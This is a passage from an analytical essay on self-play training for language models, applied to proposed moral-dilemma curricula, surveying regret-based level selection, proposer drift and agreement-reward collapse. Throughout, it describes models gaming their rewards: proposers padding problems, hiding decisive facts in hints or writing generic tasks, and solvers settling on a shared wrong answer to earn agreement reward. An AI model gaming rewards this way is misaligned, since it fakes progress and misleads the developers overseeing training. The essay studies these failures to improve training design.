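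Ordinary training can miss such levels because rare levels barely affect the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one level in 1,000 is distinguishing. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average can still produce this mouse. A proposer that maximises regret can concentrate on the levels where the mouse loses nearly everything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within a small margin of minimax regret is within the same margin of the best score on every mix of levels, including one made up entirely of distinguishing levels.

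To test this, they varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten in three games. The first was the game with the corner. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests, and the wrong goal was to hoard keys. They compared random sampling with the robust form of level replay and with ACCEL, which also makes edited copies of high-regret levels, for example by moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

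Under random sampling, the mouse learned the right goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key games, or 1% in the dish game. Every regret-based method succeeded at 1% in the corner game, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000. With one exception, regret-based selection picked distinguishing levels more often than random sampling did, although their share of training still fell as they became rarer.

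Going by the training settings, ACCEL would have generated roughly 1.6 million random levels per run in the corner and dish games. At the lowest share of distinguishing levels, only about 16 of these were distinguishing. ACCEL kept and copied them because the mouse did so badly on them. On the earlier assumptions, the first experiment planned in Moral-Absolute-Zero might contain about two examples of a comparably rare dilemma, so a handful of examples could be enough if the reward distinguishes them from other dilemmas.

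When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, there were none to select, and copying levels with the restricted edits could not create any. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits place the cheese anywhere. ACCEL then prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal, even though the original mix had no distinguishing levels.

The exception was the key game, where distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, and ordinary levels had three keys and ten chests. The mouse could open at most three chests in either, but it was less likely to come across them by chance when there were only three. Without exact regret, ACCEL used the highest score the mouse had ever achieved on a level as its estimate of the best achievable score. This estimate tended to be too low on distinguishing levels, so they seemed to have little regret even when the mouse was playing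 them badly. ACCEL did worse than random sampling in this game but succeeded when it had exact regret, which suggests that the estimate caused the failure.

Even with this exception, these experiments are the best evidence that a proposer can seek out rare cases that matter. However, they concern rare situations rather than rare failures within a situation. The mouse fails a distinguishing level nearly every time it meets one, so a single visit reveals high regret. By contrast, a solver that refuses 999 times in 1,000 to help the violent man find his former wife has an average regret of only 0.001 on that case, so the proposer gets no more reward for it than it would under Absolute Zero.

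### Why regret succeeds in one world and stalls in another

The two results are consistent because the cheese-seeking mouse sees the whole maze, while the T-maze agent can't see the goal. "Go to the cheese" is the right policy on every level of the corner game, so a single agent can reach zero regret on all of them. A proposer that seeks high regret there finds levels the agent can still learn from. In a T-maze, high regret reflects only the agent's missing information about where the goal is.

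Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their proof to worlds with hidden information, where the guarantee weakens by the difference between the irreducible regret in the worst mix of levels and that in the mix the agent will actually face. In Beukman and colleagues' game, the worst mix is all T-mazes, which have an irreducible regret of 1, while ordinary mazes have none. The agent is therefore guaranteed to score within 1 point of the best possible score on ordinary mazes. Scores on those mazes range from 0 to 0.9, so any agent would meet this guarantee.

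Regret should therefore help a proposer of dilemmas with a rare case if a better answer exists and the solver can work it out from the text. The research station may well meet these conditions, but the ventilator case doesn't unless the system recognises that the best achievable score for that case is low.

### Finding the best achievable score for a dilemma

Regret improves on the success-rate formulas by giving the proposer the maximum reward, rather than nothing, for a dilemma that the solver always answers terribly. It can also reflect stakes if the judge takes more points off for worse mistakes. Both advantages depend on knowing how good an answer could have been.

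For the mazes, a graph algorithm supplied that number. In the key game, it checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests on each level. Ethics has no such calculation, and even in games one is often impractical. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because computing it requires the optimal policy. The paper instead uses a measure of learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time.

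One substitute is the best of the solver's own answers. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, applied this to a language model, with a reward model as judge. Their system samples several answers to each prompt, estimates regret as the highest score minus the average (or minus the lowest, in one variant), and writes variations on the prompts where this gap is large. In a test of general instruction following, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way had a win rate of 62.4% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, compared with 52.6% after ordinary training.

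With dilemmas, however, this estimate would lose the advantage that makes regret attractive. If the judge scores each answer 1 or 0, the highest score minus the average is exactly Absolute Zero's reward. The proposer would again get no reward for a dilemma that the solver always gets wrong, much as the key game's distinguishing levels seemed to have little regret. It would again be rewarded for the ventilator case if the judge scored answers at random. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the same two errors in game training, where poor regret estimates can overemphasise tasks on which the agent does badly because of randomness and overlook informative ones.

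A stronger model could set the standard instead, as the second agent does in PAIRED. Dennis and colleagues' result guarantees that, at equilibrium, the first agent does at least as well as the second on every level, but not that it does better. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) adds that if the second agent stops improving, the proposer can't continue to train the first. In value training, the solver would learn to match the stronger model's moral judgment as the judge scores it, and a case that both models got wrong would have no regret.

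The most promising recent substitute is a hint that gives the key insight for a task but not the answer. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes small games and tool-use tasks as programs, each with such a hint. The model then attempts each task 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the difference in average score is the estimated regret. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the games averaged 58.3 on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning, compared with 53.0 for the best alternative that used a fixed set of tasks. Each program checks the answers to its own task, so these results may not extend to tasks that need a judge.

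Still, the idea suits dilemmas surprisingly well. A hint for the research station might be to ask who benefits from the rationing rules. If the solver's answers improve when it gets the hint, a better answer was within reach and the solver had overlooked it. With a coin-tossing judge, no hint would raise the average score in the ventilator case, so its expected regret would be zero before rounding. (Chance differences would still pay a little, because the system counts negative regret as zero.)

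The full reward that Liu and colleagues use would undo much of this benefit. Regret has a weight of only 0.4, so it can add at most 0.4 to the reward for any case. The other 0.6 rewards tasks that the solver gets right between 40% and 60% of the time, which is also the success rate that a judge deciding at random would produce. The ventilator case would therefore earn close to 0.6 without teaching the solver anything.

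The proposer could also game the hint by leaving a decisive fact out of the dilemma and putting it in the hint, as it could with the reference answer in Moral-Absolute-Zero. The estimated regret would then be high, and no amount of practice could remove it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a similar case from game training, a PAIRED experiment in which the proposer's reward was the gap between two agents' scores. The proposer appeared to apply stronger forces to the main agent while making the task easier for the other, and the researchers did not fully determine how it told them apart.

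All these substitutes still need a judge that scores the rare cases correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. In the maze, the program that awards the points has access to the cheese's location, but a moral judge could have learned the same shortcut as the solver. If the judge also favors following the written rules, it will give the solver full marks for doing so at the research station, and the proposer will have no incentive to write another case like it.

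## What language-model proposers drift toward in mathematics and code

Researchers know in advance every kind of level a maze-building program could produce, because it can only move walls and cheese, but a language model can write any problem that fits into words. Researchers have examined the output of proposers trained on mathematics and code to find out what they write after many rounds of reward. Some proposers made their problems needlessly complicated. Others repeated old problems in new words or fell back on stock forms that language models write easily. Each drift has a plausible counterpart in moral dilemmas, although the comparison has weak points.

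### Needless complexity

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) ran self-play for about 200 rounds, much longer than earlier work. The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. In each round, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem as a stepping stone to each one the solver had not yet proved. The solver, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for Lean, then tried each theorem eight times.

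As in Absolute Zero, the proposer earned 1 minus the success rate. It earned nothing for theorems that the solver never proved or that were among the easiest 30% of the batch. The team multiplied this reward by a score from a third role, the guide. The guide is a copy of the starting model that compares each proposed theorem with its target. It rates the proposal's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also gives a redundancy rating of 1 if the theorem has premises that the proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. The score is

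relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero. A very relevant theorem with a simple conclusion and no spare premises scores 8. A theorem with a complexity rating of 3 or 4 scores zero, however relevant it is.

Without the guide, about 4 million model outputs into the run, the proposer began to write far more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but they were poor stepping stones to the target theorems. Eventually over 80% had either-or conclusions ("A or B or C"), compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. With the guide, both figures stayed close to those of the targets.

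A likely reason is that an either-or statement is true if any one of its parts is true. The proposer can keep a theorem provable while adding parts that make it harder for the solver to find the one to prove. The success rate then stays in the rewarded range, but the solver mostly practises sorting through irrelevant parts.

The guide changed the proposer's style more than the final results. Bailey and colleagues extrapolate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. With or without the guide, training with the proposer clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

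The guide also depended on human taste. The team read the proposer's output during a long test run, noted its flaws and instructed the guide to score them lower. The rubric lists either-or conclusions as a fault, so the guide suppressed a flaw that people had already noticed. It is an open question whether it would catch a new one, and Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to need a guide that learns during training.

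Questions can also become cluttered as a proposer adds conditions. Li and colleagues print questions from successive rounds of R-Zero. A first-round question is about how many ways there are to choose three members from a committee of ten. A fourth-round question calls for arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" with the vowels together and in alphabetical order and no identical letters adjacent, and then for the probability that the last letter is M. Li and colleagues present this as growing sophistication, which it partly is, but the conditions have little to do with one another. *G-Zero* (2026), a self-play design for open-ended questions, guards against padding by penalising long hints, because a proposer might otherwise use length alone to shift the solver's answers.

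A moral counterpart, constructed for illustration, might have six stacked conditions:

> A nurse sees that a colleague has recorded a dose of medicine the patient never received. The colleague is also her landlord. The patient is the hospital director's brother, and he has asked in writing that nobody discuss his care. The nurse once promised her mother never to inform on anyone, a reporter is waiting in the lobby, and the ward's computer deletes its records at midnight. Should she report the missing dose?

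Without the extra conditions, the solver would almost always answer yes, so the proposer would earn no reward. Adding them may lead different attempts to focus on different details and reach different answers, which would earn the proposer a reward even though the patient still needs the medicine.

The analogy is weak on what counts as clutter. A premise in Lean is redundant if the theorem can be proved without it, but people can disagree about whether the promise to the nurse's mother matters. Real cases are also often messy. A guide that preferred clean ones might mark down the research station case, where the difficulty lies in who wrote the rationing rules. The Lean rubric would also need rebalancing, because it deducts only one point for any number of redundant premises, and most of a dilemma's clutter would be in its premises.

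### Repetition in new words

R-Zero already penalises questions that are worded like others in the same batch. Li and colleagues found that its questions still became more similar in substance as training went on, both to those of earlier rounds and to each other. The penalty fell over the same rounds, which on its own would suggest growing variety.

They call this a diversity illusion and trace it to two flaws in the penalty. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer can repeat a question from an earlier round without being penalised (the "local" illusion). It also compares only wording, so two questions that need the same method count as different if their sentences differ (the "surface" illusion). In one example, the proposer generated three phrasings of a question about how many arrangements of "MATHEMATICS" have no two vowels adjacent. In another, it generated a question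 about painting ten houses in three colours and then one about painting twenty houses in ten colours, both with no two neighbours alike.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds. Under R-Zero, the share judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. They instructed GPT-4o to count questions that used the same technique as duplicates and to answer "duplicate" when in doubt. These instructions partly explain why both percentages are high, so the increase is more informative than the level.

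Their system, R-Diverse, addresses each flaw. It stores the questions from all earlier rounds, and the proposer loses reward if a new question is too close to any single stored question or to the collection as a whole. To compare skills instead of wording, a second model translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, replacing all names with neutral variables. A puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits then becomes almost the same program as one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles. The solver also reviews some old questions in each round so it doesn't forget them.

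With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse raised the average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 52.6 over five rounds. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and then fell to 42.9, almost its starting score. The larger model in the study showed the same pattern, though R-Zero's fall was much smaller. Removing the memory penalty lowered R-Diverse's score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of skills lowered it by 2.1. With both in place, GPT-4o still judged 53% of the last round's questions to be duplicates.

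Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, measured the narrowing of generated questions. An algorithm sorted about 12,500 existing competition problems into 128 clusters by similarity of meaning, and each generated question was assigned to the nearest cluster. Mishra's proposed method, Prism, rewards the proposer for writing questions that fall in neglected clusters.

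| | Starting model | R-Zero | Prism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters with at least some questions, of 128 | 89 | 65 | 107 |
| Share of questions in the ten largest clusters | 61% | 80% | 42% |

Training with R-Zero made an already uneven distribution of questions more uneven. One cluster received 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average per cluster and almost two-fifths of the total. Nearly all of them asked for the smallest number *n* that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

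Prism multiplies the usual reward for suitable difficulty by 1 + 5e^(−r), where r is the number of recent visits to the question's cluster divided by the average across clusters. Visit counts carry over between rounds. The multiplier is 6 for a cluster the proposer has never visited, about 2.8 for an average one and very close to 1 for the polynomial cluster. Because the bonus multiplies the difficulty reward, an unsolvable question still earns nothing, however unusual it is.

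The map may somewhat overstate Prism's variety, because Mishra measured coverage with the same clusters that the reward used. The benefit to the solver was small. On one benchmark it scored 81.0, compared with 79.6 under R-Zero, and changing the bonus weight from 5 to 1 or 8 lowered its score below R-Zero's. Mishra's explanation is that a small bonus is too weak to change what the proposer tends to write, while a large one pushes it toward obscure clusters at the expense of quality. Some of these differences could also be noise.

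Learnability rewards do nothing to discourage repetition. Tasks with the same success rate can exercise different skills, as *CompassPlay* (2026) points out, so a proposer that aims only for a certain rate has no reason to vary the skills. In ethics, it might produce a series like this one, again constructed for illustration:

> A supervisor can divert a runaway ore cart from five miners onto a track where one is working. A dam operator can save five campers by opening a gate that will drown one angler. An engineer can redirect toxic gas from a ward with five patients into a room with one.

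All three are the trolley problem with different characters, but they share so few words that a penalty on similar wording would not exclude any of them.

Defining a duplicate in general is harder. Li and colleagues acknowledge that translating questions into code may not work in domains that are hard to formalise. A filter for moral dilemmas would have to reduce each one to its structure, and choosing that structure is a moral judgment. A filter that recorded only how many people live and die would delete the transplant case as a copy of the trolley problem. To keep the contrast that makes the transplant case instructive, it would also have to record whether the one person's death is the means of saving the others.

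Near-copies are also more useful in ethics than in mathematics. They can reveal inconsistencies worth correcting, such as a solver diverting the cart but not the gas. Small changes can also matter, since making the one patient the engineer's daughter might well affect what the engineer should do, whereas repainting the houses never affects the method for counting them.

A map like Mishra's would also be fixed before training, and it couldn't represent kinds of problems that its source collection lacks. A map drawn from ethics textbooks could show every region as covered even if it left out the research station.

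### A return to familiar forms

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a version of R-Zero for five rounds with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and found that almost all of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. Over that step, the solver's average score on the proposed questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with the larger one, so most questions had become easy. The estimated number of distinct question types stopped growing just as early. Standard measures of word overlap and novelty stayed flat throughout, so they did not detect the narrowing.

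The instructions were to write competition-level mathematics problems, but by the fifth round the larger proposer was writing simple word problems about Sarah, who bakes 60 cookies on five trays of twelve, and a farmer who plants apple trees in rows.

The reward doesn't explain this drift, because the proposer gets no reward when more than 70% of the solver's answers agree. In the last round, only 6.4% of the larger proposer's questions were in the rewarded range. It seems to have returned to material it could write fluently, even though this was no longer rewarded. The samples that Li and colleagues print from the same algorithm moved in the opposite direction, gaining conditions. Dineen and colleagues changed how the solver's answers were marked, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the contrast is a reason to be careful about predicting a moral curriculum from a reward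 formula alone.

Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens the proposer can use before each batch, except those it needs for formatting. Since the blocked set keeps changing, the proposer can't keep reusing the same phrases and templates. With the larger model, blocking 25% raised the share of questions in the rewarded range to 17.6% and the solver's average on six benchmarks from 39.4 to 43.8. Blocking 25% hurt the smaller model, which gained a point only when 15% was blocked. With dropout, the proposer's own answers to its questions were also wrong somewhat more often.

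To check whether the questions themselves had improved, the team kept only those whose answers an outside model confirmed and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. The model averaged 41.3 with the dropout questions and 38.2 with the ordinary ones. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a proposer's choice of questions affects what a solver learns, because the filtering removed most of the noise from wrong answers.

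Yu and colleagues argue that in subjects without a checker, proposers favour clean tasks close to their original training data and neglect rare, demanding ones such as subtle metaphors and logical paradoxes. They did not measure this in a self-play run, but they did measure how varied models' questions were before any such training. When asked for 1,000 questions without being given examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced a set about as varied as 12 completely distinct questions. GPT-5.5's set was about as varied as 11.

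Those two models are far stronger than any of the trained proposers described here, which had at most 8 billion parameters. Scale may reduce some of the drifts. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools through self-play, reports that proposers rarely exploited the reward, and did so less when the starting model was stronger. A leading model might therefore write fewer convoluted dilemmas. The figures from Yu and colleagues give less reason to expect more varied ones.

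A constructed example of a familiar moral form:

> An employee discovers that a friend at work has been inflating his expense claims. He begs her to say nothing. Should she tell their manager?

The case sets loyalty against honesty, has two obvious options and could come from any course on workplace ethics. A proposer that defaulted to what it writes most fluently would produce many cases like this one and few like the research station case.

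The analogy with mathematics may understate the danger of drifting toward stock dilemmas. A familiar mathematics problem is usually easy, so it soon stops earning a reward, and the developer can see the success rate climb. A stock dilemma that divides the judge, such as the ventilator case, could keep earning a reward while every measure of difficulty looked normal. But practice on stock dilemmas is less wasteful than practice on word problems about trays of cookies, because people do bring such dilemmas to chatbots.

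### Why a closed loop runs short of new material

All three drifts fit a more general argument by Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) that a self-play loop can keep improving only if each round's tasks contain more learnable information than the last (*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*).

By this they mean patterns that a particular learner can absorb and reuse. Suppose someone wants to describe a set of tasks X as briefly as possible. The description has two parts, a model P of the patterns in the tasks and a record of everything that P fails to predict. The best P minimises

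length of P + average of log(1/P(X))

and the learnable information is the length of this best P. Endless copies of one sum contain very little, because a tiny model predicts them all. Random digits also contain very little, because no model predicts them and the whole description goes into the second part. The amount depends on the learner as well, since a small model may find only noise where a larger one finds a pattern.

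The hundredth version of the trolley problem would add almost nothing by this measure. Neither would a coin-tossing judge's verdicts on the ventilator case.

In a closed loop, everything the model produces comes from what its parameters already hold. Liu and colleagues accept that such a loop can still make progress, because some problems are easier to pose than to solve. For example, a proposer can multiply two large primes and give the solver the product to factor. This adds no new information, but the solver has to work out a method it could not use before. Once the solver has learned what it can from such tasks, the proposer has to find another kind, and without outside material it tends to reuse the old ones.

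Moral dilemmas fit this account only in part, because writing a dilemma doesn't give the writer its answer, whereas someone who multiplies two primes already knows the factors. Liu and colleagues say their method, which exploits the gap between posing and solving problems, currently works only where answers are easy to verify.

Their own experiment offers limited support. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with Absolute Zero's method for nine rounds. They estimated the learnable information in each round's tasks by training a model on them and adding up how much better it predicted each task at the end than when it first saw it. The solver's reward rose overall in all three types of task, but the learnable information did not rise steadily. For tasks that ask for a program to match given examples, it was about 76,000 bits for two rounds, 459,000 for the next two, 77,000 for two more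 and 474,000 in the last. These jumps between two levels may partly reflect the estimation method, which takes the estimate from whichever pass through the data gives the best fit.

The Lean experiments support the argument more strongly. When Bailey and colleagues stopped showing the proposer unproved theorems and removed the guide, it wrote many difficult theorems, but the solver proved no more of the targets than it did without a proposer. When they left the proposer untrained, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer could write, and the proposer wrote fewer useful ones.

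Under one training method, the solver also became so consistent that it proved nearly every theorem either on every attempt or on none. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had almost nothing to learn from. A chatbot that has already been through value training may be close to this state from the start. If it answers most moral questions the same way every time, a new proposer would get rewards mainly from the questions the chatbot still answers inconsistently, and many of those could be contested dilemmas.

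Liu and colleagues conclude that the loop should seek out new material, such as documents on subjects where the solver is failing. But access to documents alone isn't enough. *SCOPE* (2026) gives its proposer documents to base open-ended tasks on, and without quality checks the proposer exploited the reward by writing generic tasks unrelated to the documents.

Moral-Absolute-Zero is partly open in this sense, because its preference model would learn from human moral judgments. But that information would reach the solver only as scores for its answers to dilemmas the proposer had already written. Apart from the few classic cases at the start and anything a human reviewer added, nothing in the loop would lead the proposer to situations it had missed.

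## What happens when the answers cannot be checked

In self-play on mathematics and code, a checking program marks the solver's answers and rejects tasks that have no definite answer. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these two jobs and found that rejecting bad tasks matters more for keeping training stable. This is a problem for ethics, where it isn't clear what would make a dilemma a bad task.

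### Seven runs with and without a gate

The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what short Python programs print. As in Absolute Zero, the same model wrote the programs and answered them. The team varied three things:

- The solver's reward. It either compared each answer with the real output or paid for agreement. Under the agreement reward, an answer that 12 of the 16 attempts have in common earns 12/16.
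- The proposer's reward. This was always 1 minus the solver's success rate, but success meant matching either the real output or the output that the proposer had predicted.
- The gate, a filter on which programs enter the training data. When it was on, a program had to run without failing and give the same output twice. When it was off, anything in the right format got in.

They repeated all seven runs in a toy language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result.

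| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in toy language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own prediction | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own prediction | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
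| Own prediction | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Model before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

When the proposer used its own predictions, the solver used agreement and the gate was on, neither reward depended on the real outputs. The interpreter influenced training only by rejecting programs, and the solver still reached 0.67. For ethics this is the most encouraging number in the table. It suggests that a gate doesn't have to know the right answer to a dilemma, only whether there is one. (The solver's most common answers presumably also have to be right often enough for agreement to point the right way.)

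All four ungated Python runs ended below 1%, including the two that graded the solver against the real output. In those two, the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depends on details such as random ordering or how the computer displays decimals. This made the "correct" output partly arbitrary, like the verdicts of a wavering judge. The same two set-ups stayed near their starting scores in the toy language, which can't express such programs. The solvers rewarded for agreement got worse in the toy language too, so ambiguous outputs can't fully explain their failure.

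### Why agreement can pay more for bad tasks

Under the agreement reward, the average reward for a task is found by squaring each distinct answer's share of the attempts and adding the squares. Suppose that 10 of 16 attempts at a program with a definite output are right and the other six give six different wrong answers. The average is (10² + 6 × 1²)/16², or 0.41. If another program has no definite output and the solver always answers "None" to such programs, all 16 attempts match and the average is 1.

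Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a shared wrong answer, corrupted tasks earned more reward than clean ones. In Python, the gap between the agreement reward and the true accuracy approached 1 within about 200 steps, so the solver's answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. Training can't easily correct this, because when all 16 answers earn the same reward, the update has no higher-scoring answer to reinforce.

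A moral solver could find its own equivalent of "None", such as ending every answer by recommending that the people involved consult an ethics committee. If the system compared only the conclusions, the solver would get the highest score on the transplant case, the ventilator case and every other dilemma, and the agreement would look like moral consensus.

When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed in fewer steps if the proposer's reward used the real outputs than if it used the proposer's predictions. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They argue that a proposer with access to the truth writes clean, well-structured programs, and that the solver's answers to these agree sooner.

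I'd be wrong to lean on it heavily, though.

The explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. It also conflicts with the toy-language results, where the run with the better-informed proposer ended at 0.38 and the other at 0.18. The safer conclusion is that a good proposer can't make up for a solver's reward that doesn't depend on the truth. In ethics, clearly written dilemmas from a strong model might only make the solver's answers unanimous sooner.

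### How much can leak through

Real gates are imperfect, so the team also tested gates that let in some invalid programs. These gates admitted every valid program and gave each invalid one a fixed chance of admission, which the team varied between runs. All of these runs used agreement for the solver and the proposer's own predictions for the proposer.

At a 5% chance, accuracy on new programs of the same type fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between agreement and accuracy in the training data rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the new programs was still 0.651 at 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader test that included other kinds of task did not show this collapse. Its score at 40% was 0.329, slightly above the starting value of 0.313, and fell below that value only at 70%.

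Training tolerated less leakage than theory for fixed sets of tasks would have predicted. According to that theory, training should keep working as long as the checker accepts valid items more often than invalid ones, which was true here at every leak rate below 100%. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to the loop, in which bad tasks in the training data also change what the proposer writes next.

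They also tried loosening the gate late, running 150 strict steps and then allowing a 5% leak. By step 500 this run scored 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. This is odd because the same leak from the start had lowered the score by less than a point. Either the timing matters or runs vary a good deal, and one such run isn't enough to tell which.

The early warning in these experiments was the gap between agreement and accuracy. Nobody can compute that gap for dilemmas, so a developer would see only that agreement was rising. The nearest substitute is a fixed set of consensus cases with answers from people, and these cases would have to resemble the ones the proposer currently writes. Scores on a general ethics benchmark, like those on the broad test, could remain good while the solver's answers to the proposer's own kind of case got much worse.

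A strict gate doesn't keep the loop productive forever either. Late in the strict run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training data. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 while it practised on stored programs, and then stalled. Leaks didn't help, because the solver lacked new programs of suitable difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside, which fits the argument that a closed loop runs short of new material.

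### What could serve as a gate for dilemmas

Requiring two matching grades for each answer would be a weak filter, because a judge that tossed a coin would still let half of all contested dilemmas through. Getting that below 5% would take six matching grades. The thresholds from Python may not apply to ethics, but half is high by any standard seen so far.

Repeated grading also detects a faulty judge only if its verdicts vary. If the judge always favours the younger patient, the ventilator case passes every time. Catching this requires several judges with different training, or people, and a rule that admits a dilemma only when they agree. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar measurement for the opposite purpose, giving its proposer extra reward for questions on which several variants of the solver disagree. In mathematics, the variants may disagree because only some of them have worked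 out the answer. But variants with firm, differing preferences about the ventilator case could disagree indefinitely, and the proposer would keep earning the reward.

Another approach is to check the facts behind a verdict without checking the verdict itself. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions about images. A model turns each image into a structured record, and fixed programs write a question from the record and compute its answer. A checker then tests every fact the answer depends on, one short claim at a time, and discards the question if any claim fails. Human raters judged 94% of the resulting answers correct, compared with 76% for majority voting.

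A dilemma gate could split a scenario into claims in the same way. It might check that one ventilator can't safely serve both patients, or that the scarce drug at the research station treats the illness. This would remove dilemmas based on medical or legal mistakes, but it wouldn't show who should get the ventilator.

Heakl and colleagues also drop questions that a model can usually answer without seeing the image. A moral version of this filter would delete a detail from the story and check whether the right answer changes. The nurse should report the missing dose even if the reporter in the lobby is deleted. At the research station, deleting the fact that one of the sick wrote the rationing rules might well change the answer. But the test needs a source of right answers other than the solver. A solver that overlooks who wrote the rules will answer the same way with or without that fact,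 so a filter that relied on the solver's answers would discard the case the solver most needs to practise.

A logic solver can usefully confirm that two duties conflict, but none of these checks ensures that exactly one answer is right, as the Python check does. Requiring agreement comes closest, but it removes contested dilemmas from the curriculum altogether.

### Labels get worse as questions get harder

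R-Zero filters its questions by how much the solver's answers agree, which is a much weaker check than running a program. Heakl and colleagues, citing R-Zero's own paper, report that the accuracy of its pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 63% during training. They cite a similar fall, from 72% to 61% over three rounds, for VisPlay, a system that trains on questions about images. In *AERO* (2026), only 35% of majority-vote labels were correct by the fifth and last round. A method that corrects answers by counterfactual reasoning also lost accuracy over those rounds, but it remained much more accurate than the majority vote.

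The decline is partly a sign of success, because the proposer is writing harder questions, as intended. But it also exposes a conflict in the design. The proposer gets the highest reward for questions on which the solver's uncertainty is highest, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions.

Training can tolerate some wrong labels. *RISE* (2026), which also trains on images, reports gains from imperfect labels and suggests that a model can practise useful reasoning on a question even when its label is wrong. But without a quality supervisor, part of its training became unstable in later stages. When Heakl and colleagues had people check 500 generated questions, 24% of the majority-vote labels and 18% of the labels from a model judge were wrong, so a fair amount of error seems normal in training loops that still improve the model.

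Pseudo-labels can even become more accurate during training, as they did over three rounds in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026). Its method starts with a small set of easy mathematics problems with known answers and then moves to harder, unlabelled ones. With easy labelled problems making up 10% of the data, it outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on the fully labelled set. The gains may not last much longer. In a test with the same settings, Yu and colleagues found that two models improved for three rounds, from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6, and then gained little or declined.

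Starting from easy labelled cases would take little effort in ethics, since people agree about cases such as a lost wallet or a man hunting for a woman he tried to kill. Moving on to harder cases would be more of a problem than in mathematics, where a harder problem still has an answer and a solver that has mastered the easy ones has a fair chance of finding it. People may disagree about a harder dilemma, and the vote will still produce a label for it.

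### Three loops without a checking program

Some researchers have run self-play on requests with no right or wrong answer, such as requests for emails, plans and advice. Of the self-play loops people have trained, these are the most similar to moral self-play. They differ from one another mainly in what they reward the proposer for.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores the solver's answers, and the proposer's reward is the negative of the average score. Tasks that the solver always fails therefore get the highest reward, whereas in Absolute Zero they get none. Like regret, this reward would favour a dilemma that the solver always answers terribly, but it would also be just as high for a request that nobody could answer well, which regret would not be.

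The printed examples hint at this. After 500 iterations, the proposer generated a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student-led projects. After 1,000, it generated a task to design a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, the task was to create a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. The solver attempted the last two, although its answers described them as extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Its submarine design put the water pressure at 100 metres at about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, but the correct figure is about 11 times. Three examples don't establish a trend, but a moral proposer with this reward might similarly come to generate cases in which every option is terrible and the judge gives all of them low scores.

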